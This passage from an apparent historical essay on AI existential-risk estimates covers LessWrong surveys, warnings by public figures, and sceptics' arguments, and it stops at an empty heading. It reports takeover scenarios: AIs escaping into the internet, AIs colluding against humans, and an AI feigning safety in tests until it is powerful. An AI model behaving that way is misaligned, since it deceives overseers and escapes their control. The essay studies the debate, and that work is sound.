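Kruel put his questions to a few dozen researchers and a handful of LessWrong readers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who then wrote on the site as Yvain, surveyed many more of its readers. His first survey, in 2009, had 166 respondents, and the four from 2011 to 2014 had more than a thousand each. Although Yudkowsky's writing had shaped the site, most of its readers did not name AI as the greatest danger. In each survey from 2011 to 2014, engineered pandemics came first and unfriendly AI came second or third.

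In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander reported that the 1,090 respondents had a mean age of 27, and that 89% were male and 43% were students. Only 43 respondents worked in AI.

### The ranking

Alexander asked which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". The table shows the share of respondents who chose each answer, starting with 2011, the first survey to get more than a thousand responses.

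| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
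| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Rank of unfriendly AI | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |

The columns add up to less than 100% because some people skipped the question or wrote in their own answer. For environmental collapse in 2011, Alexander's post gives 12.3%, but 145 votes out of 1,090 is 13.3%.

AI's moves between second and third place mean little because the margins were small. In 2012 AI was 11 votes behind environmental collapse and 5 ahead of nuclear war, and in 2014 it was again 5 votes ahead of nuclear war. Engineered pandemics led AI by 14 votes in 2011 (194 to 180), which could easily be chance, but the lead grew to 112 votes in 2012 and stayed large after that.

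The list also had two pandemic options but only one for AI. Respondents who feared disease but had no view about its source had to pick one of the two pandemic options. In 2011, 26% of respondents chose one or the other, and between 28% and 32% did in the later surveys.

Respondents in computing jobs voted much like everyone else. About 14% of them chose AI in 2012, and nearly 24% chose an engineered pandemic.

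A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 700 million people alive, so the question was not about extinction. As one reader pointed out in 2012, it was not about existential risk in Bostrom's sense either, because humanity might recover even from a plague that killed 95% of people. The 90% threshold probably led more readers to choose pandemics than a question about extinction would have. In the 2008 Oxford poll, the median respondent thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to cause extinction.

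### A vote is not a probability

Each respondent could choose only one disaster, and the choice doesn't tell us how likely they thought it was. Suppose nine readers hold these views:

| Readers | Engineered pandemic | AI | Nuclear war | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 5% | Pandemic |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 1% | AI |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 12% | Nuclear war |

AI came second with three votes, but readers gave it probabilities ranging from 2% to 20%. The three who voted for AI gave it the lowest probabilities, and the four who gave it the highest all voted for something else.

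None of the four surveys from 2011 to 2014 included a question about the probability of an AI disaster, although Kruel had asked readers for a conditional version of that probability in *Survey*.

AI also lost some votes because of the 2100 deadline. Alexander asked when the Singularity would happen and told people who didn't expect one to leave the answer blank. The median date in 2011 was 2080, but a quarter of those who answered said 2150 or later. Someone who was sure superhuman AI would arrive in 2150 and kill everyone would still have had to vote for a different disaster. The median date moved from 2067 in 2009 to 2090 in 2014, but AI's share of the vote was almost the same in 2014 as in 2011.

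### The chance of reaching 2100

Alexander also asked for the probability that humanity would get to 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. In 2011 the mean answer was 67.6% and the median was 80%, with the middle half of answers between 50% and 90%. The mean was lower because a minority were very pessimistic. In each of the next three surveys, the median was again 80% and the mean was between 71% and 73%.

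The LessWrong median of 80% for survival implies a 20% chance of catastrophe, very close to the Oxford poll's 19%. But the Oxford figure covers only extinction, while the LessWrong figure also includes disasters that leave hundreds of millions of survivors. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the typical LessWrong reader was a little more hopeful than the typical person at the Oxford conference.

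A reader's survival answer and vote together limit the probability she could have given to an AI catastrophe. For example, a reader might give catastrophe a 20% chance and divide that among the eight listed dangers, with no overlap. If she votes for AI, its share must be at least an eighth of the total, or 2.5%, and could be the whole 20%. If she votes for something else, AI's share can be at most half the total, or 10%, and could be zero. If everyone who picked a disaster in 2011 had started from the same 20%, their average probability for an AI catastrophe could have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 12%.

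It's also unclear how well these readers could put numbers on their beliefs. Alexander tested them with trivia questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. In 2011 they were slightly underconfident about the year Newton published his *Principia*. In 2012 he asked when Thomas Bayes, the statistician behind Bayes' rule, was born, and the people who felt about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time, which Alexander called atrocious. Commenters on *2012 Survey Results* replied that one question can't measure calibration (how well people's confidence matches their accuracy), because Bayes was born earlier than most people would guess, so nearly everyone erred in the same direction. The 2014 survey had ten questions, and by one reader's analysis, respondents expected to get 4.8 right on average and got 4.4, which is only mild overconfidence. I would not treat this as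 strong support for the 80%, though, because trivia answers can be checked the same day, unlike a long-range forecast.

### Involvement and the fear of AI

More involved readers were more likely to choose unfriendly AI as the likeliest disaster, according to a commenter on *2011 Survey Results* who analyzed answers from 822 respondents. They also expected the Singularity sooner and gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe. The commenter measured involvement by combining respondents' time in the community, their karma (points that other users award for posts and comments), and how much they had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning.

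The commenter reported that these differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, and with 822 people even a modest difference can be significant. In 2011, 420 respondents had read about three-quarters of the Sequences or more, and 180 respondents in total chose AI. Even if all 180 were among the 420, most of the heaviest readers chose something else.

One explanation is that people who read more had learned the arguments and found them convincing. Another is that people who already found them convincing stayed, while the rest lost interest. A third is that the earliest members were different from the start, because they had come from Overcoming Bias when Yudkowsky was writing there.

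The commenter found that more involved members were also more likely to be libertarians, but this link disappeared when the commenter left time in the community out of the measure of involvement. The commenter guessed that early members had brought their politics with them from Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog. The link between involvement and fear of AI remained, so the views of the earliest arrivals probably don't fully explain that link.

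It is harder to tell whether reading the site changed people's views or whether those who already agreed were more likely to stay. Someone who likes Yudkowsky's arguments has more reason to finish hundreds of his essays and to post often, so reading and karma are partly measures of prior agreement. Doubters also had plenty of opportunity to leave. In 2012, about three-quarters of the people who had posted in the site's main section had taken the previous survey, compared with about a quarter of those who only read the site.

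Readers' views on cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, are slight evidence against mere conformity. Yudkowsky recommended it, yet in 2011 the most involved readers gave it a lower chance of working than others did, even though they were more likely to have signed up. This may have been a fluke, because in 2012 Alexander found no effect of time in the community on belief in cryonics. Learning and the tendency of worried readers to stay probably both contributed to the fear of AI. To find out how much each contributed, someone would have to question the same people when they arrived and again a few years later.

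The 2014 survey found a related pattern, in which respondents who agreed more with MIRI's mission tended to give lower answers to the question about catastrophe. The correlation was weak, at −0.17, and accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the answers. The organisers thought it weird that such people should believe less in catastrophic risk, but they seem to have read the result backwards. The average answer was 72%, in line with earlier years, so the number must be the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe. MIRI's supporters were therefore slightly more worried than other readers, as one would expect.

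### Did the vote count against groupthink?

Readers argued about the 2011 result as soon as it appeared. One thought it looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5% of respondents had read most of the Sequences but only 16.5% put unfriendly AI first. He wondered whether the issue was too hard to grasp, whether the institute had explained it badly, or whether the respondents were right not to rank it higher. Another reader replied that if 83.5% had put it first, people would probably have called that groupthink.

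The reply is fair up to a point, because a critic who would hold any result against the institute learns nothing from the survey. A third reader had expected LessWrong to overestimate the danger from AI, since concern about AI was part of the reason the site existed. The vote made him less confident of that, but he saw no reason for a bias in the opposite direction, so he still thought the community's view of the danger should be adjusted downwards.

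His position seems the most reasonable of the three. The vote is good evidence that respondents weren't all repeating the founder's opinion, but it doesn't rule out milder groupthink. Far fewer than 16.5% might have chosen AI in a similar group of young, technically minded people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. Some respondents were also hostile to the site. When the 2012 survey asked for short descriptions of LessWrong, one person wrote "EY cult", using Yudkowsky's initials, and another complained of "worrying groupthink". Votes from people like these would make the community look more independent of Yudkowsky than its committed members were.

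Other readers thought the first critic had misread the question, which asked for the most likely disaster, not the most worrying one. A person could think unfriendly AI was half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times as bad, and so vote for nuclear war as the most likely disaster while worrying far more about AI. Someone could also support the institute without thinking unfriendly AI was the main threat, in the hope that a Friendly AI would protect humanity from plagues and wars. Yudkowsky's reasoning in 1999 was close to this. Another reader objected that if a Friendly AI was fifty years away and some other disaster might strike within ten or twenty, people should work on that disaster directly.

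Few respondents seem to have donated to reduce the risks they feared most. In 2014 the average respondent reported giving $512 a year to MIRI or its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and $63 to all other groups that worked on existential risk. The median gift to each was zero, so a few large donors account for these averages. After engineered pandemics came first again, one reader complained that the community had done almost nothing about them and resolved to do more himself. Others answered that the United States government already spent billions of dollars a year on biosecurity, so a LessWrong reader could do more good by working on a danger that got less attention.

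## Warnings from well-known scientists and business leaders, 2000 to 2015

Between 2000 and 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and several other famous scientists and business leaders warned that AI might take over from humanity or destroy it. A remark by Hawking could reach newspapers all over the world, while each LessWrong survey reached fewer than two thousand people. Almost none of these scientists and business leaders gave a probability, and several had taken the argument from the small circle of writers who had been making it for years.

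### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) wrote that his alarm began in 1998, when he heard Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them.

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism keeps multiplying after the original mistake. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. Companies were also developing them for profit.

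His account of the danger from AI differs from Good's in that the robots only have to reproduce and compete, not be exceptionally good at designing their successors. He expected computers to become a million times as powerful by 2030, through twenty doublings in thirty years. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that it would then be a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He quoted Moravec on what might follow. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, almost all of which died out within a few thousand years after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He thought robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would likewise drive prices beyond what people could pay, though governments could support humans by taxing those industries, perhaps for a long time.

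Joy added his own experience as an engineer. He had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and believed that people overestimate their ability to design things.

Joy borrowed his numbers, Leslie's 30% risk of extinction and Kurzweil's better than even chance of survival, and neither was for AI alone. He didn't mention that Leslie's figure covered five centuries, so a reader who applied it to the twenty-first century alone would have overestimated Leslie's risk more than fourfold. His essay also reported that physicists had once put the chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Unlike the two borrowed figures, that calculation started from known physics.

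Joy rejected both moving into space and building defensive shields. He argued that moving into space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them, while shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He thought the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", or giving up the research that led to the most dangerous technologies. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 had built on that decision. He admitted that verification would be harder this time, because the same research had commercial uses and inspectors would have to look inside companies.

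Brown and Duguid, who wrote about how people use technology, compared Joy's fears with the predictions of the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. They thought Joy had left out how societies respond to new technology. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends a single trend, but the absence of a nuclear war so far doesn't show that the risk was small. Kurzweil was willing to give up a few specific capabilities, such as machines that could copy themselves in the wild, but he argued that a broad ban would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground.

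### Hawking in 2001

In an interview published in September 2001, the German magazine Focus asked Hawking whether intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super-race was more likely to succeed humanity. He replied that there was "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over", but didn't say which was more likely. He pointed out that genetic changes would take about 18 years to show their effects, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would become about 4,000 times as fast in 18 years, though speed is not the same as intelligence.

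The Independent reported that Hawking wanted to genetically engineer humans so that computers would not overtake them. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, agreed with him about the pace of machine intelligence but thought genetic engineering was far too slow to keep up. Kurzweil's website then asked Hawking for his original words. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, concluded that translation from English to German and back had distorted them. Hawking had urgently recommended connecting brains directly to computers, with genetic engineering as a longer-term measure.

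### Price and Tallinn at Cambridge

Huw Price, a philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, founded the Cambridge centre in 2012 with Rees, who had given civilisation even odds of survival in 2003. Price told the Associated Press that November that intelligence would probably escape the constraints of biology in this century or the next. He worried about machines whose interests did not include humans, rather than malicious ones. He predicted when such machines might arrive but didn't estimate how likely they were to do harm.

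Tallinn came closer to giving a number. Price recalled in the New York Times in 2013 that Tallinn told him in a taxi in Copenhagen that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Those diseases together cause very roughly half of all deaths in rich countries. If Tallinn's chance of dying through AI was *a*, his chance of dying from one of the diseases was about half of what remained, or (1 − *a*)/2. *a* must then be more than a third for AI to be the more likely cause. If he was comparing AI with each disease separately, at about a quarter of deaths each, *a* need only be more than a fifth. Either figure would apply only to his pessimistic moments, and an accident that killed him need not have killed everyone.

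### Hawking, Musk and *Superintelligence* in 2014

In May 2014, while the film *Transcendence*, about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas, Hawking published a newspaper article with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Hawking et al. (2014) wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain, and cited Good on the intelligence explosion. They gave no probability or date.

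They complained mainly that few people were doing serious research on the problem outside the Cambridge centre, FHI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. As the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, and Tegmark had just helped found the Future of Life Institute. The Independent put only Hawking's name in its headline, so a casual reader could easily have thought an outsider had written the article.

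That June, Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told CNBC that there were "some scary outcomes" and mentioned the *Terminator* films. He had also invested in DeepMind, Legg's company, and Fortune (2017) attributed the investment to the same worry. In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At a conference in October he imagined a program that was supposed to get rid of spam and calculated that the best way was to get rid of humans. This is similar to Bostrom's example of the giant calculator. Later that month he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

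Musk gave a timeframe for the danger only once, in a comment on the website Edge. In November 2014, Edge published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, described Hawking and Musk as believing that the machines "must be stopped", although the article Hawking signed had asked for research, not a halt. Musk's comment appeared on the site and disappeared within minutes. He wrote that AI was advancing at close to an exponential pace, and that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was "in the five year timeframe. 10 years at most." According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed that he had written the comment but said he had intended it as an email to Edge's founder.

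Musk's prediction is hard to judge right or wrong. "Something seriously dangerous" might mean an expensive accident or human extinction, and he didn't make clear whether he expected the event itself by 2024 or only a real chance of one. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years* turned this into a definite prediction about robots, which Musk's comment didn't mention. He was worried about "digital superintelligences" escaping into the internet.

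Musk's evidence was what he had seen at companies like DeepMind, which readers could not check. It did not come from Bostrom, who expected human-level AI much later. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) explained that Bostrom and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, put more weight on late dates than the most cited AI scientists did, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. MIRI wanted safety research to start early because it expected the work to take several decades. Musk used the same two periods again in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), predicting that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten.

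Hawking gave his most quoted warning that December, when the BBC asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak. He said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He again used Good's reasoning, and added that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The next year he told a London conference that computers would overtake humans within a hundred years, according to *Stephen Hawking on A.I*. He was forecasting AI's abilities, and did not say how likely a bad outcome was.

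### The open letter of January 2015

After its conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Its early signatories included Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and leading deep learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and thousands of others signed later.

The letter is much milder than the warnings of the year before. The signatories repeated, nearly word for word, a sentence from the newspaper article by Hawking and colleagues about everything civilisation has to offer being a product of human intelligence. But they left out the article's claim that AI might be the last event in human history. They called for research to make AI systems do what people want and to avoid "potential pitfalls". They didn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and they gave no probabilities.

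A longer document accompanied the letter and mostly concerned nearer problems, such as unemployment, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and verifying that software works. It also discussed the intelligence explosion and quoted a Stanford study that raised, as a research question, whether people might one day lose control of superintelligent systems that threatened humanity.

A researcher who thought extinction through AI impossible could therefore have signed the letter without contradiction. CNET nevertheless reported in its headline that AI experts had signed a letter to protect mankind from machines. The signatures are good evidence that many researchers thought safety work worthwhile, but not that they thought the risk of extinction was high.

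Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days later, which paid for most of its first research grants.

### Gates and Wozniak

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit later that month that he was concerned about superintelligence. He said he agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He expected machines to do many jobs first, without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. This timetable was much slower than Musk's. In March he recommended Bostrom's book at a conference in China.

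Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, sounded far more certain. He told the Australian Financial Review in March that computers would take over from humans, "no question", and might get rid of slow humans to run companies more efficiently. He said Hawking and Musk had predicted the same. But he didn't know whether people would end up as gods, as family pets or as ants that get stepped on. By June he expected people to become pets, and he told an audience in Texas that this would turn out well for humans.

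### Warnings and estimates

Analysts can compare a probability with other probabilities, multiply it by the size of a loss or score it against what happens. A warning that AI "could" end humanity doesn't allow this, because it is consistent with a risk of 0.1% or 90%. At MIT, Musk ranked AI first among existential threats, but the largest threat can still have a low probability. In the 2008 Oxford poll, for example, AI tied for first with a median estimate of 5%.

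Warnings have a different purpose from estimates, and people can agree on a warning while disagreeing greatly about the odds. Nilsson wanted safety research to begin at once, although he estimated the risk at only 0.01%. Legg, whose estimate ranged up to 50%, signed the same open letter as researchers who thought such fears were far-fetched.

The number of famous people who were worried is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many had learned of the danger from one another or from the same books.

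| Person | Nearest thing to an estimate | Known sources |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Leslie's 30%, Kurzweil's "better than even" | Kurzweil, Moravec, Leslie |
| Hawking, 2001 | "A real danger" | None named |
| Tallinn, reported 2013 | More likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease | Yudkowsky's essays |
| Price, 2012 | Machine intelligence this century or next | Tallinn |
| Hawking and colleagues, 2014 | None | Good, Vinge |
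| Musk, 2014 | Serious danger in five to ten years | Bostrom's book, contact with DeepMind |
| Gates, 2015 | A concern some decades away | Musk, later Bostrom's book |
| Wozniak, 2015 | Takeover certain, outcome unknown | Hawking and Musk |

MIRI thought that both Musk's and Hawking's comments of 2014 seemed to draw heavily on *Superintelligence*. This is clearly true of Musk from August onwards, but Hawking gave his first warning in 2001, thirteen years before the book, and his newspaper article and Musk's remark on CNBC also appeared shortly before it. Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reproduces a Financial Times interview in which Hawking repeated his 2001 answer almost word for word, including the figures of 18 years and 18 months. The book gave people who were already uneasy a detailed argument to cite, and persuaded others to worry, but Bostrom did not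 offer a probability of disaster of his own that they could repeat.

An endorsement is still some evidence for an argument if the endorser could have found a mistake in it. Russell had worked on AI for decades, so his agreement is better evidence than that of a physicist or a company founder. Other AI researchers examined the same argument and rejected it, and one of them answered Hawking in an article called *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*.

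## Why sceptics thought the estimates were too high

Few sceptics gave lower estimates of their own. Most rejected a claim that the high estimates relied on: that AGI was near, that it would improve itself quickly, or that its goals would be harmful unless its builders took special care. Some doubted that anyone could put a number on the risk. The sceptics also disagreed with one another. Hanson expected machines to transform the economy, while others saw no reason to take superintelligence seriously.

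### The worry is premature

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*, in reply to Kurzweil. He expected the Singularity by 2045, largely because computing power was growing steadily. Allen and Greaves argued that fast computers are not enough without the right software, and that writing it would first require a scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because as scientists learn more about the brain, they find more detail and need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They accepted that the Singularity might happen one day, but did not expect it by 2045 without breakthroughs that nobody could predict.

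Kurzweil answered that the brain's design can't be so complicated, because it has to fit in the human genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of this concerns the brain. That limits how complicated the genome's instructions can be, but we can't infer from it how soon people will understand the brain those instructions produce. A better reply is that AI may not require understanding the brain. An engineer who trains a program on examples doesn't need to know how the brain does the same job, or even how the program does it.

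The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. He thought that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce a machine with the intentions of a lizard. In his view, people had confused real progress in one part of AI with progress on the far larger problem of building a machine with intentions of its own.

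Brooks could be right about timing, but the argument he was answering never assumed that machines would be malevolent. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, made the same complaint about many critics in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). It agreed with Stuart Russell that these critics discussed conscious machines with negative emotions and ignored machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* also found that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were common.

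Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of this objection in March 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's comparison is mainly about when to start work. It is a good reason to expect little danger in the next few decades, but it doesn't show that AGI would be safe once it arrived.

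### One system is unlikely to pull ahead

Hanson took superintelligence more seriously than most sceptics did. He thought past jumps in economic growth were a reason to watch for a transition in the next century that might last several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times as fast. He doubted "foom", the idea that one small project could build an AI that improves itself until it is more powerful than the rest of the world. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts that MIRI collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

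Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if self-improving tools let small groups take over the world, Engelbart's group should have had a decent chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. He concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small ones that accumulate across a large community.

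He expected AI to develop in the same way. He distinguished a system's "architecture", its few most important design features, from its "content", the many small, separate parts it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share it, copy it and follow common standards, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains. He argued that throughout history, natural selection and the human brain had changed very little while the things they designed improved. An AI that could rewrite itself would break this pattern, because each improvement would also make it better at designing. He saw no sign that improvements become much harder to find near the human level, since evolution had produced humans from earlier apes without needing exponentially more time for each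 step. Hanson answered that the brain's obvious flaws show that better designs exist, but not that anyone can find them quickly, just as a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much improvement a takeover would require. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario implied growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or a doubling at least every three hours. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it only about a million times better, which he called nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky said Hanson had misread him. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI had nanotechnology. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for that stage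 if both men were measuring the same thing. But they may not have been, because Hanson meant total capacity to do things, roughly like economic output.

Yudkowsky also objected that even if no AI outpaced the others, all of them together might outpace humans and agree to cut people out of the economy. Hanson replied that the AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating people. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how, without any sudden jump, people might hand more and more decisions to AIs because the AIs do the work better, until the AIs become very hard to replace.

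Hanson reportedly put the chance that an AI built by a very small group would foom and destroy the world at about 1%, which he thought was enough to justify precautions. His estimate of existential risk from all kinds of AI, including brain emulations (human minds copied into computers), was between 1% and 50%. The upper end is the same as Legg's, so doubting foom did not necessarily mean being optimistic about AI.

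In a 2017 post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson compared AIs to firms and governments. These are more powerful than any individual, yet law, competition and social norms mostly keep them under control. He thought the rest of society had little reason to work on AI risk so early unless foom was likely. He said much the same in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in 2019, reasoning that people would know more about the problem later.

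A post on Econlib (2013) agreed that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but its writer was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, and argued that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination. That is a fair rule for most questions, but it helps little with a machine that nobody has built yet.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and Ng. Most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

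Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, summarised its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They gave no probability and little of the reasoning behind the scepticism, but they did contrast their meeting at Asilomar with the biologists' meeting there. The biologists had met during a moratorium on research to deal with a fast-developing technique, while AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

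The panel recommended research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer-term problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability. These recommendations were in tension, because the chairs expected the technical research to improve understanding of how likely an intelligence explosion was, but the panel was ready to reassure people before anyone had done that research.

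The panel is still good evidence that leading researchers in 2009 were not alarmed. Its members were chosen for their contributions to AI, not for an interest in its dangers, so the selection effect that affects the Oxford poll is weaker here. But a summary by two chairs can't show how many members agreed, or how strongly. Horvitz and Selman both signed the open letter of 2015, and Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces that study back to the panel. A commentary printed with Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012) called continued discussion and better ways for people and computers to work together the most important safeguards.

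### Goals need not be harmful by default

Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at the Singularity Institute, introduced the phrase "Scary Idea" in an October 2010 blog post. He couldn't find a complete statement of the institute's argument, so he reconstructed it from essays and conversations.

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans | Plausible but beside the point, because nobody would build an AGI that way |
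| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them | Not established |
| Once an AGI is intelligent enough, rapid self-improvement is fairly likely and humans could not stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has clearly matched a highly intelligent human |
| Rapid self-improvement will very probably end badly unless the AGI's design is provably Friendly | No convincing argument for it |

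He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe. He preferred to build simple AGIs, teach them and study how their values developed, since he expected a good theory of AGI ethics to come from such experiments.

Yudkowsky had argued in an essay the year before that human values are fragile. He imagined a mind with every human value except boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, which most people would consider a terrible waste of the future. Although the example shows that losing one value can matter enormously, it doesn't show that an AGI raised among people would lose one.

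The disagreement about experiments is harder to resolve. Goertzel's plan works if dangerous systems first pass through a long stage when people can still correct them. It fails if an AI can look safe in tests while waiting until it is powerful enough to act, a possibility Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the institute had warned about that same year. So how much experimenters can learn in time depends on how gradual progress is, which was also the main disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

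### AI as a tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong in May 2012. He criticised the expected-value estimates that some people used to justify donations to the institute, and argued that it had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent", which carries out whatever action it has calculated to be best. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it, then leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. An advanced tool could answer questions in the same way, by describing the best plan, its likely effects and the alternatives. People would then reject a plan to cure a disease by killing the patients. Karnofsky thought developers would naturally build tools before agents, and that advanced tools could help people work out how to make agents safe.

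Yudkowsky replied in June that Google Maps is safe partly because drivers know what they want from a route and can easily judge the answer. He argued that a plan for a new medicine or a new economy might have millions of consequences, and the AI would have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it would have to identify the ones people would object to, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. He considered tool AI one of many proposals that AI safety specialists should examine.

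In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen also raised an economic objection to the idea that AI would remain a tool. Branwen argued that agents would be more useful than tools, because they act without waiting for a person and can gather the information they need, and that competition would therefore push companies to turn their tools into agents.

Karnofsky changed his mind about the importance of the risk. By 2015 GiveWell had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for it, approached senior computer scientists, and found the critics' arguments "largely unconvincing". It thought that if researchers had signed that year's open letter without considering loss of control, that was itself a reason for concern. In 2016 Karnofsky named the subject as one of three important issues on which he had changed his mind, and the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell, made it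 a priority. He still did not fully share Yudkowsky's view, and GiveWell continued to think that advanced tools might come before agents and greatly change the situation.

### Declining to give a number

Goertzel said he did not know how to estimate the odds of a rapid takeoff with any confidence, and Pei Wang had declined to give Kruel a probability.

The objection that the evidence can't support an estimate of 20% applies equally to low estimates, such as 0.01% or the panel's "low likelihood". GiveWell accepted that the uncertainty was extreme, but still thought society should prepare because the danger was plausible and the stakes were very large.

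### How each objection changes an estimate

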